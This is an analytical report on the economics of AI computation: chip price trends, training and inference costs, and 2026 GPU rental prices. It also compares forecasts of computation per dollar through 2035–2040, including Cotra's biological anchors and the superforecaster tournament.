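The first row is not credible for the 2030s, because seven more doublings of annual output would need 128 times as many wafers, memory chips and power connections as at the peak. The other rows give 4% to 10% a year, a more reasonable allowance for experience. Even this may be too high for logic, where each new process brings back some of the early yield problems. Adding the whole amount to a measured trend in chip prices would also double-count learning, since past learning is already part of that trend.

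The shortage weakens one reason for foundries to pass on savings. Taiwan's foundries kept prices low to win orders and gain experience sooner. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the foundries would have charged about 9% more if they had ignored future learning. A foundry whose factories are already full can't gain experience any faster by charging less.

#### A slump in orders

Under Wright's law alone, a slump only slows the fall in costs, as the last row of the table shows. But a slump also reduces economies of scale. Running a factory at half capacity raises the cost of each wafer by a third to a half of the price of an N3 wafer, which cancels the savings from one to two doublings of cumulative production. Manufacturers would still have to cut prices to fill their factories, so chip prices could fall while production costs rose.

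Wright's law also assumes that manufacturers retain what they learn from production. A manufacturer that lays off engineers or closes a production line may have to relearn part of the process later. The data include too few slumps to determine how much this matters.

A long slump would slow density growth mainly by holding back research. If research spending stopped growing while researchers' productivity kept falling by 6% to 7% a year, the rate of density growth would halve about every 11 years. It would fall from the 7% a year in TSMC's current plans to 3.5% by about 2040. This probably overstates the slowdown, because productivity falls as researchers use up the easier improvements, which they would do more slowly if spending were flat. Other chip buyers, such as phone makers, would also keep paying for some research. But a slump around 2030 could postpone processes planned for 2035 and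 later, just as the current boom may bring some of them forward.

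## What training and inference have cost in practice

What AI developers pay depends on chip prices and production costs, as well as how many chips a job needs, how long they run, what their owner charges and how much computation the model requires.

### Training runs up to 2023

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the training costs of 41 models that appeared between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each one ranked among the ten models with the most training computation at its release. Cottier and colleagues valued the hardware at the start of each run and charged the run for the value it lost in use:

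amortised hardware cost = starting value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32.

A year has 8,760 hours, and the factor of 0.32 corresponds to hardware losing about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. The estimate then adds 23% for the network and the cost of electricity.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times as much as the training run. Training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high but grow at nearly the same rate. The growth rate is less certain than the interval suggests, because Google doesn't sell its TPUs and Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the chips' manufacturing cost. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to 2.9-fold a year.

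On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and electricity about a tenth. These figures cover only the final training run. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the study also estimated the cost of staff, experiments and failed attempts. Developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, and computing hardware 47% to 64%. Halving the price of hardware would therefore have lowered the cost of developing these models by only 24% to 32%.

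### AI supercomputers

Developers train their largest models on AI supercomputers, which are clusters of AI chips on a single site. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 of them and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The 16-bit speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, their hardware cost 1.9-fold after inflation, and their power needs 2.0-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the growth in price-performance:

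2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32, or about 32% a year.

This is close to the 33% a year in Epoch AI's older GPU data but well below the 49% it found for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. One reason for the gap is that the supercomputer trend counts only 16-bit speed, so it misses the gains from shorter number formats. It also ends in March 2025, before most of the jump in speed per dollar that came with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. And it includes servers and networks, which may not have improved as fast as the chips.

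Leading systems also use the newest and most expensive chips. Hardware cost per chip rose about 19% a year, while the number of chips per system and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. The result depends on the accuracy of the cost data, and Pilz and colleagues expect one estimate in ten to be wrong by more than a factor of three. The systems that held the record in 2019 and 2025 show much slower progress than the trend. xAI's Colossus cost 35 times as much as Summit, a US government machine, and was just over 50 times as fast, so speed per dollar rose only about 1.5-fold in six years. This may be partly because public projects often get large discounts.

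#### How bills grow while operations get cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats computation as the product of spending and hardware price-performance. If spending grows 1.9-fold and each dollar buys 1.32 times as much computation, total computation grows 2.5-fold. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, and the last row of the table follows from their figures.

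| | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading system in 2030 if trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost per trillion FLOP/s | $35 | $10 |

Hardware costs would grow 29-fold even as the price per unit of computing speed fell by 71%. The $200 billion hardware figure excludes buildings and power equipment. If those made up 30% of the total, as in the investment figures from Creative Strategies, the site would cost about $285 billion. Pilz and colleagues think companies could probably obtain the chips and the money, but doubt that one site could get 9 GW of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

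Training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, while the cost of supercomputers grew 1.9-fold. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer training runs and rising staff costs, but only the first can be right, because the 2.4-fold figure excludes staff. Longer runs are enough to explain the difference, since Cottier and colleagues use an estimate that training times grew 1.2-fold a year, and 1.9 × 1.2 is about 2.3.

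### Rental prices rose in 2026

Many developers rent chips by the hour. Rental prices reflect what an hour of a chip's computation is worth now, unlike purchase prices, which reflect what buyers expect a chip to earn over several years. Rental prices mostly rose in the second half of 2026.

An hour on an H100 cost $3.28 in early September on Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four NVIDIA chips by 17% to 21%, starting in October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). At the end of November, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and reported that the H100's price had also risen that week.

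The exact rental price of an H100 is hard to determine. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 an hour for mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. The transaction price is lower than Ornn's September figure, but the two may come from different sets of deals, and Ornn's own price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days. All of these prices are far above SemiAnalysis' cost figures for the H100, which range from $1.17 to $1.78 an hour.

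#### Old and new chips cost about the same per operation

In Ornn's September prices, the newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, 2.06 times as much as the H100, and its 16-bit speed is 2.3 times as high. A customer who switched to it therefore got only about 11% more computation per dollar. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, the same change of generation gave 76% more. During a shortage, customers who can't get Blackwell chips bid up the rent of H100s, and chip owners keep most of the benefit of better hardware.

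The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and does arithmetic no faster, but it has more memory and about 40% more memory bandwidth. It rented for $4.56 an hour, 39% more than the H100. Customers evidently pay a lot for memory, which makes sense if many of them use the chips to generate text.

### How long chips stay useful

A chip's cost per FLOP depends strongly on how long it generates revenue, as well as on its purchase price. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, accused large technology companies of assuming unrealistically long chip lives to make their profits look higher.

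Rents in 2026 are evidence against him so far. The H100's rent was rising, even though a chip from 2022 should be worth just over a quarter of its original price after four years at the yearly loss of value that Cottier and colleagues assume. A server with eight H100s costs $270,000, plus 23% for networking, or about $41,500 per chip. Rented out 80% of the time at $2.74 an hour, each chip would bring in about $19,200 a year, or $18,000 after electricity. The owner would recover the hardware cost in about 2.3 years, not counting the building and staff.

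Once an owner has paid for a chip, it makes sense to keep running it as long as the rent covers the running costs. An H100 and its share of the server use only about 14 cents of electricity an hour, so rents could fall a long way before owners had reason to switch these chips off.

Scarce power could lead companies to retire older chips much sooner. NVIDIA's Rubin performs 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, so a company that can't get a larger grid connection may gain by replacing H100s that still earn money. Today's high rents also depend on a shortage of new chips. A glut would push the rent of an H100 down towards the cost of doing the same work on newer hardware, and Burry's criticism could then prove right for chips bought at the peak.

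### Training runs in 2026

Developers rarely publish the cost of individual training runs, but Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit on the computation used for many of its models. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal to limit how fast AI advances. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, far less than outsiders had assumed.

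backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification from Anthropic that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A reply to that post by Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost $190 million at the October transaction price. The same computation would cost about $290 million on B200s at their November price. Anthropic probably pays less, since large customers negotiate long contracts. Including experiments and failed attempts at the rates Cottier and colleagues assumed raises the H100 figure to between $230 million and $760 million. Their trend for the most expensive models reaches about $1 billion for the final run alone by the start of 2027. Most Claude models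 seem to have cost much less than that, though the comparison doesn't show what the largest ones cost.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the small amount of computation these models needed to rapid algorithmic progress. Part of his evidence is that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning starts, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement must therefore have come from later training or from how the models use computation when they answer. Reinforcement learning and longer answers also need computation, so these data don't show how much of the improvement was achieved without using more of it. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

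### The price of a fixed level of capability

Algorithmic progress also lowers the cost of inference. Providers charge per million tokens, so researchers can track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a test. Epoch AI did this for six tests in 2025 and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score.

This range is so wide because three of the price series in Epoch AI's data end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024.

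| Score to match | Starting price per million tokens | Time until Phi 4 | Total fall | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test | $3.25 | 18 months | 27-fold | 9-fold |
| GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions | $37.50 | 21 months | 313-fold | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o on the same questions | $7.50 | 7 months | 63-fold | about 900-fold |

The rates differ because the starting prices and time spans differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already cheap, so its price had less room to fall. The 900-fold annual rate is extrapolated from seven months of data on only four models. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

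A more careful study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), found slower declines. It calculated the price of running a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Token use matters because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question. The study covers April 2024 to November 2025 and includes almost ten times as many models per test. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the price of a given score on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for software engineering was similar but was based on only 19 models.

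Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell fastest at the highest scores. On the science questions, the price of the best scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A new level of capability is expensive when only one or two large models reach it, and the price drops as developers find cheaper ways to match them. Once small models can reach the same level, the price has less room to fall.

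Newer figures also point to falling prices, but they don't track the price of a fixed capability. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Because the models in each price range also got better, the price of a fixed capability must have fallen faster. Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) cites spending data from the payments company Ramp that imply the average price fell by about 75% in one year, although companies may have switched to cheaper models.

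Newer models can also reach the same result with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI comparison in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score.

#### Why inference bills still rise

As with training, total spending can rise even as prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote more tokens per answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On the science questions, scores would have improved only about half as fast if developers had kept the cost of the test constant.

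### What made inference cheaper

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between hosting companies should keep the prices of open-weight models close to the cost of the hardware, so a faster price drop among closed models suggests shrinking profit margins. They then divided the price drop for open-weight models by the drop in hardware prices and attributed the rest, about 3-fold a year, to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the hardware gain in this calculation as about 1.3-fold a year.

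Algorithms and hardware together lower the price by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. If the price falls 5-fold to 10-fold in total, the remaining factor of 1.3 to 2.6 comes mainly from lower margins. As with chip designers' margins, this saving can come only once. Hardware accounts for only 11% to 16% of the total fall on a logarithmic scale.

"Algorithms" here covers everything that lets a model do the same task with less computation, including better software, better training data and smaller models. Smaller models account for a large part of the fall in price. In November 2021, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens and scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 64% and cost $0.08, which is 750 times less, with 58 times fewer parameters. Arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so model size explains a factor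 of about 58, and software, hardware and margins together explain the remaining factor of 13. In 2022, OpenAI cut GPT-3's price by a factor of three, from $60 to $20, without changing the model.

Developers get good performance from small models by training them on far more text than their size would normally justify, or on the answers of a larger model (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that cutting inference computation tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. This is worthwhile for a model with many users, but it means that part of the fall in inference prices is a cost that developers have moved to training.

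### Hardware and algorithms compared

Estimates of algorithmic progress in training vary even more than those for inference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured gains in training efficiency directly by training small models with each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

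The table combines these estimates with a hardware gain of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Per year | With hardware gains | Hardware's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, training | 6-fold | 7.8-fold to 9-fold | 13–18% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, inference | 3-fold | 3.9-fold to 4.5-fold | 19–27% |
| Patel and Han, small training runs | 1.9-fold | 2.4-fold to 2.8-fold | 29–39% |

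Even by the lowest estimate, algorithms contributed more than hardware. That estimate is probably too low for large models, because Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Such a design might save 10% of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 75% in a run of 10^25.

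This dependence on scale also makes the contributions of hardware and algorithms harder to separate than the table suggests. Some of the gains these studies credit to algorithms were possible only because cheaper chips and larger budgets allowed bigger training runs. If hardware improved 1.1-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, multiplying by the sixfold estimate would give a combined gain of 6.6-fold instead of 9-fold. The real loss would probably be larger, because unless developers spent more, they would have less computation for experiments and smaller training runs in which to use new methods.

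## Forecasts to 2040 and the record of earlier ones

AI forecasters need the price of computation because it limits how large a model developers can afford to train. They usually combine it with two other quantities, as Epoch AI does in one of its forecasting models:

effective computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

The last factor measures how much more each FLOP achieves than in a chosen base year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to pioneers such as Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, when computers would perform as many operations per second as the brain. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

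### Cotra's forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation training such an AI might need, then estimated when a developer could afford it.

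She assumed that one dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would then halve every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected progress to level off after about six orders of magnitude, at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. At that halving rate, hardware would not reach the limit until about 2078, so the limit hardly affects the forecast for the 2030s.

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between two trends. From 2008 to 2018 the doubling time had been about 3.5 years, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, and NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. She also expected chips designed for AI to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within a decade, with a factor of three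 from using less of the chip to move data and a factor of two from using 8-bit numbers.

Cotra wrote that her hardware forecasts were the most likely of all her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own projections. Hadshar quotes the passage in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The A100 delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the chip she had used as her reference. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Together these corrections multiply the original figure by 6 to 13.5.

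### The superforecasters of 2022

In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 forecasters, 80 of whom were superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). For one question, participants forecast the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Hadshar converted the median answers of about 30 superforecasters into an estimate of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, with the price per FLOP halving every 4.1 years until 2050. The medians of their low and high estimates imply halving times of 2.6 and 7.5 years.

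Part of the gap between 4.1 years and Cotra's 2.5 exists because the question excluded gains specific to AI, such as shorter number formats. In the long run, most of the gap comes from Cotra's greater confidence that a new technology will eventually replace today's chips. The superforecasters' reasons for expecting slow progress included physical limits, recession, a war over Taiwan and the slower decline in prices since 2010. One team suggested that processor speeds might stagnate while memory improved. So far memory has lagged instead, but the team was right that speed alone would become a poorer measure.

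Some of the pessimism came from an error. Hadshar quotes one team's admission that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted worse prices for 2024 than buyers were already paying.

The two sets of forecasts disagreed about AI mainly because of their assumptions about spending, not the price of computation. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years. With the superforecasters' figures, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that the computation for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050, compared with 46% with her own.

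### Later forecasts

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) calculates hardware progress instead of assuming a fixed rate. In the model, companies invest in hardware research, software research and larger training runs, and AI gradually takes over more of the research. The result depends heavily on how fast investment in research grows. In 2025, forecasters updated the model to match recent price-performance growth of 35% to 60% a year. To do so, they had to assume that hardware research's share of the economy grows by 14% a year instead of 1%.

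The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI scenarios, forecasts capabilities more than prices. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it estimates that AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, and it expects growth in training computation to slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that this slowdown will begin around 2029.

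An argument on the forum LessWrong includes estimates of this slowdown. The computation used in the largest training runs has recently grown about 3.55-fold a year, mainly because developers keep spending more. The forecast is that training systems will cost about $140 billion in 2028. If spending then stops growing, computation can grow only as fast as price-performance, estimated at 1.4-fold a year after inflation. A 2,000-fold increase would then take more than 22 years, compared with six at the recent rate. If spending still grows 10% a year, it would take about 18 years.

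A reply estimated growth in the supply of computing by multiplying growth in computing speed per unit of chip area by growth in the area produced. For the years after 2028, it suggested annual growth of 1.2-fold in speed per unit of area and 1.3-fold in area, or 1.56-fold overall. This is almost the same as the 1.54-fold that results from annual growth of 1.4-fold in price-performance and 10% in spending.

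The totals agree, but the prices behind them are hard to reconcile. If speed per unit of area grows 1.2-fold a year and speed per dollar grows 1.4-fold, the price per square millimetre of chip must fall 14% a year, yet wafer prices have been rising. Lower profit margins could make up the difference for a while, but participants in the debate put the avoidable margin at no more than 60% of a training system's cost. A 60% cut would cover a 14% annual decline for about six years, or until 2034 if it began in 2028.

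#### The sceptical case

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps and estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that year. Sanders had studied possible successors to the silicon transistor as a physicist, and the two expect no real successor. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, mostly through better chip design.

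A limit of a 100-fold gain in 15 years allows growth of 36% a year, which is faster than Cotra's central forecast. The paper differs from other forecasts mainly in how much computation it assumes human-level AI needs. It estimates that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, whereas Davidson uses 10^15.

#### The forecasts in one unit

| Forecast | As stated | Growth in computation per dollar | Total gain, 2026–2040 |
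|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong argument | 1.4-fold a year | 40% a year | 111-fold |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, upper limit | 100-fold in 15 years | 36% a year | 74-fold |
| Cotra | Price halves every 2.5 years | 32% a year | 49-fold |
| Superforecasters, most optimistic | Price halves every 2.6 years | 31% a year | 42-fold |
| Superforecasters, median | Price halves every 4.1 years | 18% a year | 11-fold |
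| Superforecasters, most pessimistic | Price halves every 7.5 years | 10% a year | 4-fold |

### Comparing the forecasts with prices in 2025 and 2026

Whether these forecasts were right depends on what the dollar pays for. The next table compares them with actual prices, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Converting the actual prices to 2020 dollars would raise those figures by roughly a quarter.

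| | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| **Forecasts** | |
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 | 7 × 10^17 (range 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18) |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| **Actual prices** | |
| H100, rented at $2.74 an hour (October 2026) | 5 × 10^17 |
| H100, at SemiAnalysis' cost of $1.17 to $1.78 an hour | 8 × 10^17 to 1.2 × 10^18 |
| H100, chip alone, used for four years | 1.9 × 10^18 |
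| GB200, chip alone, used for four years | 3.4 × 10^18 |

Cotra's original forecast was for rented computation. Extended by a year, it gives 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2026, almost exactly what a rented H100 provides. The match is partly luck, because the corrections she made in 2022 were reasonable, but a shortage then kept rents far above costs. Her revised figure is close only for a company that buys the newest chips, and only if the costs of servers, networks and buildings are left out.

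The superforecasters' question was about purchase prices, and by that measure their median forecast was too low by a factor of almost three. The H100, which NVIDIA announced before the tournament began, exceeded the top of their range. Hadshar reached the same conclusion in 2023 using Epoch AI's estimates.

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson warned that heavy demand for AI chips could push prices back up, and that warning has held up well. He put the rent of an A100 at $1 an hour for about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. An H100 rented in October 2026 delivered only about 45% more FLOP per dollar, a gain of roughly 12% a year, although purchase prices per unit of speed fell much faster.

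Cotra's annual rate of 32% matches the trend for whole AI supercomputers and is just below the 33% to 49% that studies of chip prices found. The superforecasters' 18% is well below all of these, but it is an average up to 2050 and could be right if progress slows later.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, also finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on hardware prices and spending. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 200%. They therefore expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Using Epoch AI's figures in Davidson's model moves the arrival of human-level AI from 2043 to 2030, so a forecast that is right about chips can still miss the date of advanced AI by more than a decade.

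Astral Codex Ten also reports that Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for treating the halving time as a single fixed number, which made her results look more certain than they were. The effect of this uncertainty grows over time. By 2040, projections using halving times of 2.5 and 4.1 years differ by a factor of 4.5.

Trend extrapolation has done well in the wider tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes and finds that individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and that even the group's median did not clearly beat it. This supports starting from the measured trend, but it is not a strong reason to expect the trend to hold until 2035, because many of these questions concerned slow-moving quantities over two or three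 years.

#### Veedrac's review of his own claims

In 2021 Veedrac argued that transistors still had a lot of room to shrink. Four years later he graded his own argument, and his review is useful because it covers the technology behind the prices.

Veedrac had found transistor density surprisingly robust, but the densest chips on sale in late 2025 were only about 35% denser than those he had plotted in 2021, which he calls a "stark lack of progress". SRAM density improved even less. After years of almost no gain, TSMC and Intel promised an increase of just under 20% with their 2 nm-class processes. Veedrac concludes that he should have recognised how serious the limit on SRAM scaling would become.

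He made the opposite mistake with DRAM, which he expected to stop getting denser. Its density has kept growing slowly, and three-dimensional DRAM now looks plausible. He had put his hopes instead in new types of memory that keep data without power. Little has been heard of most of them since, and the most prominent, 3D XPoint, is no longer made. He attributes this mistake to overestimating how much it helps to have ten possible solutions to one problem when new nanotechnologies so rarely succeed.

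Veedrac had also claimed that AI performance would rise with transistor density. Performance rose so much faster than density, largely because designers filled their chips with matrix units, that he considers the claim impossible to test. His density forecast was too optimistic, yet anyone who had used it to predict the speed of AI chips would still have guessed too low.

### From 2026 to 2035

The projection for the same nine years uses these rates and starts from the GB200, which delivers 1.76 times as much speed per dollar as the H100. The chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore cost $29 million with the GB200, compared with $51 million with the H100.

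| Growth in computation per dollar | Gain by 2035 | Chip cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 36-fold | $0.8 million |
| 1.41-fold a year (NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025) | 22-fold | $1.3 million |
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Cotra) | 12-fold | $2.4 million |
| Doubling every 4.1 years (superforecasters) | 4.6-fold | $6.3 million |
| 1.09-fold a year (logic density alone, from imec's roadmap) | 2.2-fold | $13 million |

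The full cost of a run would be higher, because servers, power and buildings bring the total for an H100 to between 1.6 and 2.4 times the cost of the chip. Spending $1 billion on chips buys 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP now and would buy between 7 × 10^27 and 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2035.

To see what each row requires, it helps to list the gains that are already in view:

- Density growth of 9% a year gives a factor of 2.2.
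- Moving from the GB200's process to the one NVIDIA uses for Rubin makes chips about 1.6 times as dense.
- Training with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones gives a factor of 4.
- A fall in NVIDIA's operating margin to 20% gives a factor of 2.4.

These four factors multiply to about 34. Growth of 1.49-fold a year therefore requires all four in full and slightly more from better chip design. It also requires that the price of silicon per unit area not rise, and that memory, packaging and power get cheaper as fast as arithmetic does. These conditions are demanding, since wafer and memory prices both rose in 2026.

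Growth of 1.41-fold a year is possible even with one modest setback, such as Rubin's process bringing no net benefit because its wafers and packages cost more. But it still requires both 4-bit training and much lower margins, unless designers find another improvement as large as the matrix units of 2017.

Cotra's 12-fold gain is easier to reach. Density growth and 4-bit training already give almost 9-fold, and Rubin's process would supply the rest. If 4-bit training worked poorly, density growth, 8-bit training and lower margins would together give about 10-fold, so her rate doesn't depend on any one of these gains.

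Density growth combined with either lower margins or 8-bit training would be enough to reach the superforecasters' median. The last row assumes that only density improves and that buyers pay the same per square millimetre as now.

### Events that could break the trend

Most of these forecasts are smooth curves. Cotra's model does not account for wars or slumps, and Epoch AI lists this omission among the model's main limitations. Forecasters who allow for such events disagree about how likely they are and sometimes about whether they would make computation cheaper or more expensive.

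#### An investment slump

A slump would first lower prices. If one began in 2030 and competition removed the 60% of system cost that the LessWrong debate treats as avoidable margin, a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computation. By 2035, buyers would be at least as well off as if computation per dollar had grown 41% a year without interruption, provided that growth apart from this one-time price cut stayed above 17% a year.

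The main dispute is whether hardware progress would continue if spending on chips stopped growing. One participant argued that research spending would then stop growing too, and that progress should fall almost to zero because each improvement takes more research than the last. The other side replied that price-performance has kept improving for decades, even though nobody could say in advance which technology would sustain it, and that wider use of AI would keep spending growing somewhat. Both sides may be right about different periods, since a research slump around 2030 would mainly delay manufacturing processes planned for 2035 and later.

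Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the most severe case, a depression, as a separate risk. They assume one depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that it would delay AI beyond 2043. Together these give a 5% chance of such a delay. An ordinary collapse in AI investment is surely more likely than that.

#### War over Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, so an invasion of the island would be the largest shock to supply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 30% chance that war derails transformative AI by 2043, and point out that sanctions alone could stop most AI chip production. If that risk is spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to about 15% for 2026 to 2035. They include other wars in their estimate and assume a world already close to human-level AI, which they think would make war more likely.

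Traders in a small prediction market, *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030*, forecast how much the FLOP/s per dollar of leading GPUs would change in the ten years after an invasion. They give a 19% chance that it would be lower than before and a 29% chance that it would have risen more than eightfold. The median forecast is an increase of a little under fourfold, compared with 16-fold for ten years of Cotra's trend. The market uses play money and has few traders, so its forecasts are weak evidence, but the shape of the distribution is plausible. An invasion would probably delay progress by many years without stopping it for good, because the United States, Japan and South Korea also have advanced chip factories.

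The superforecasters accounted for such risks in the tails of their estimates. One team quoted by Hadshar reasoned that catastrophes with a probability of about 5% should affect only the 95th percentile. This is correct for a median forecast, but a median price path therefore describes a world without any of these events.

#### AI that speeds up chip research

Models such as Davidson's usually describe research with a formula from growth economics:

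growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of the technology, such as transistor density, and I is research effort. β sets how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves, λ sets how much adding researchers at the same time speeds it up, and θ sets the overall pace. If I grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as I.

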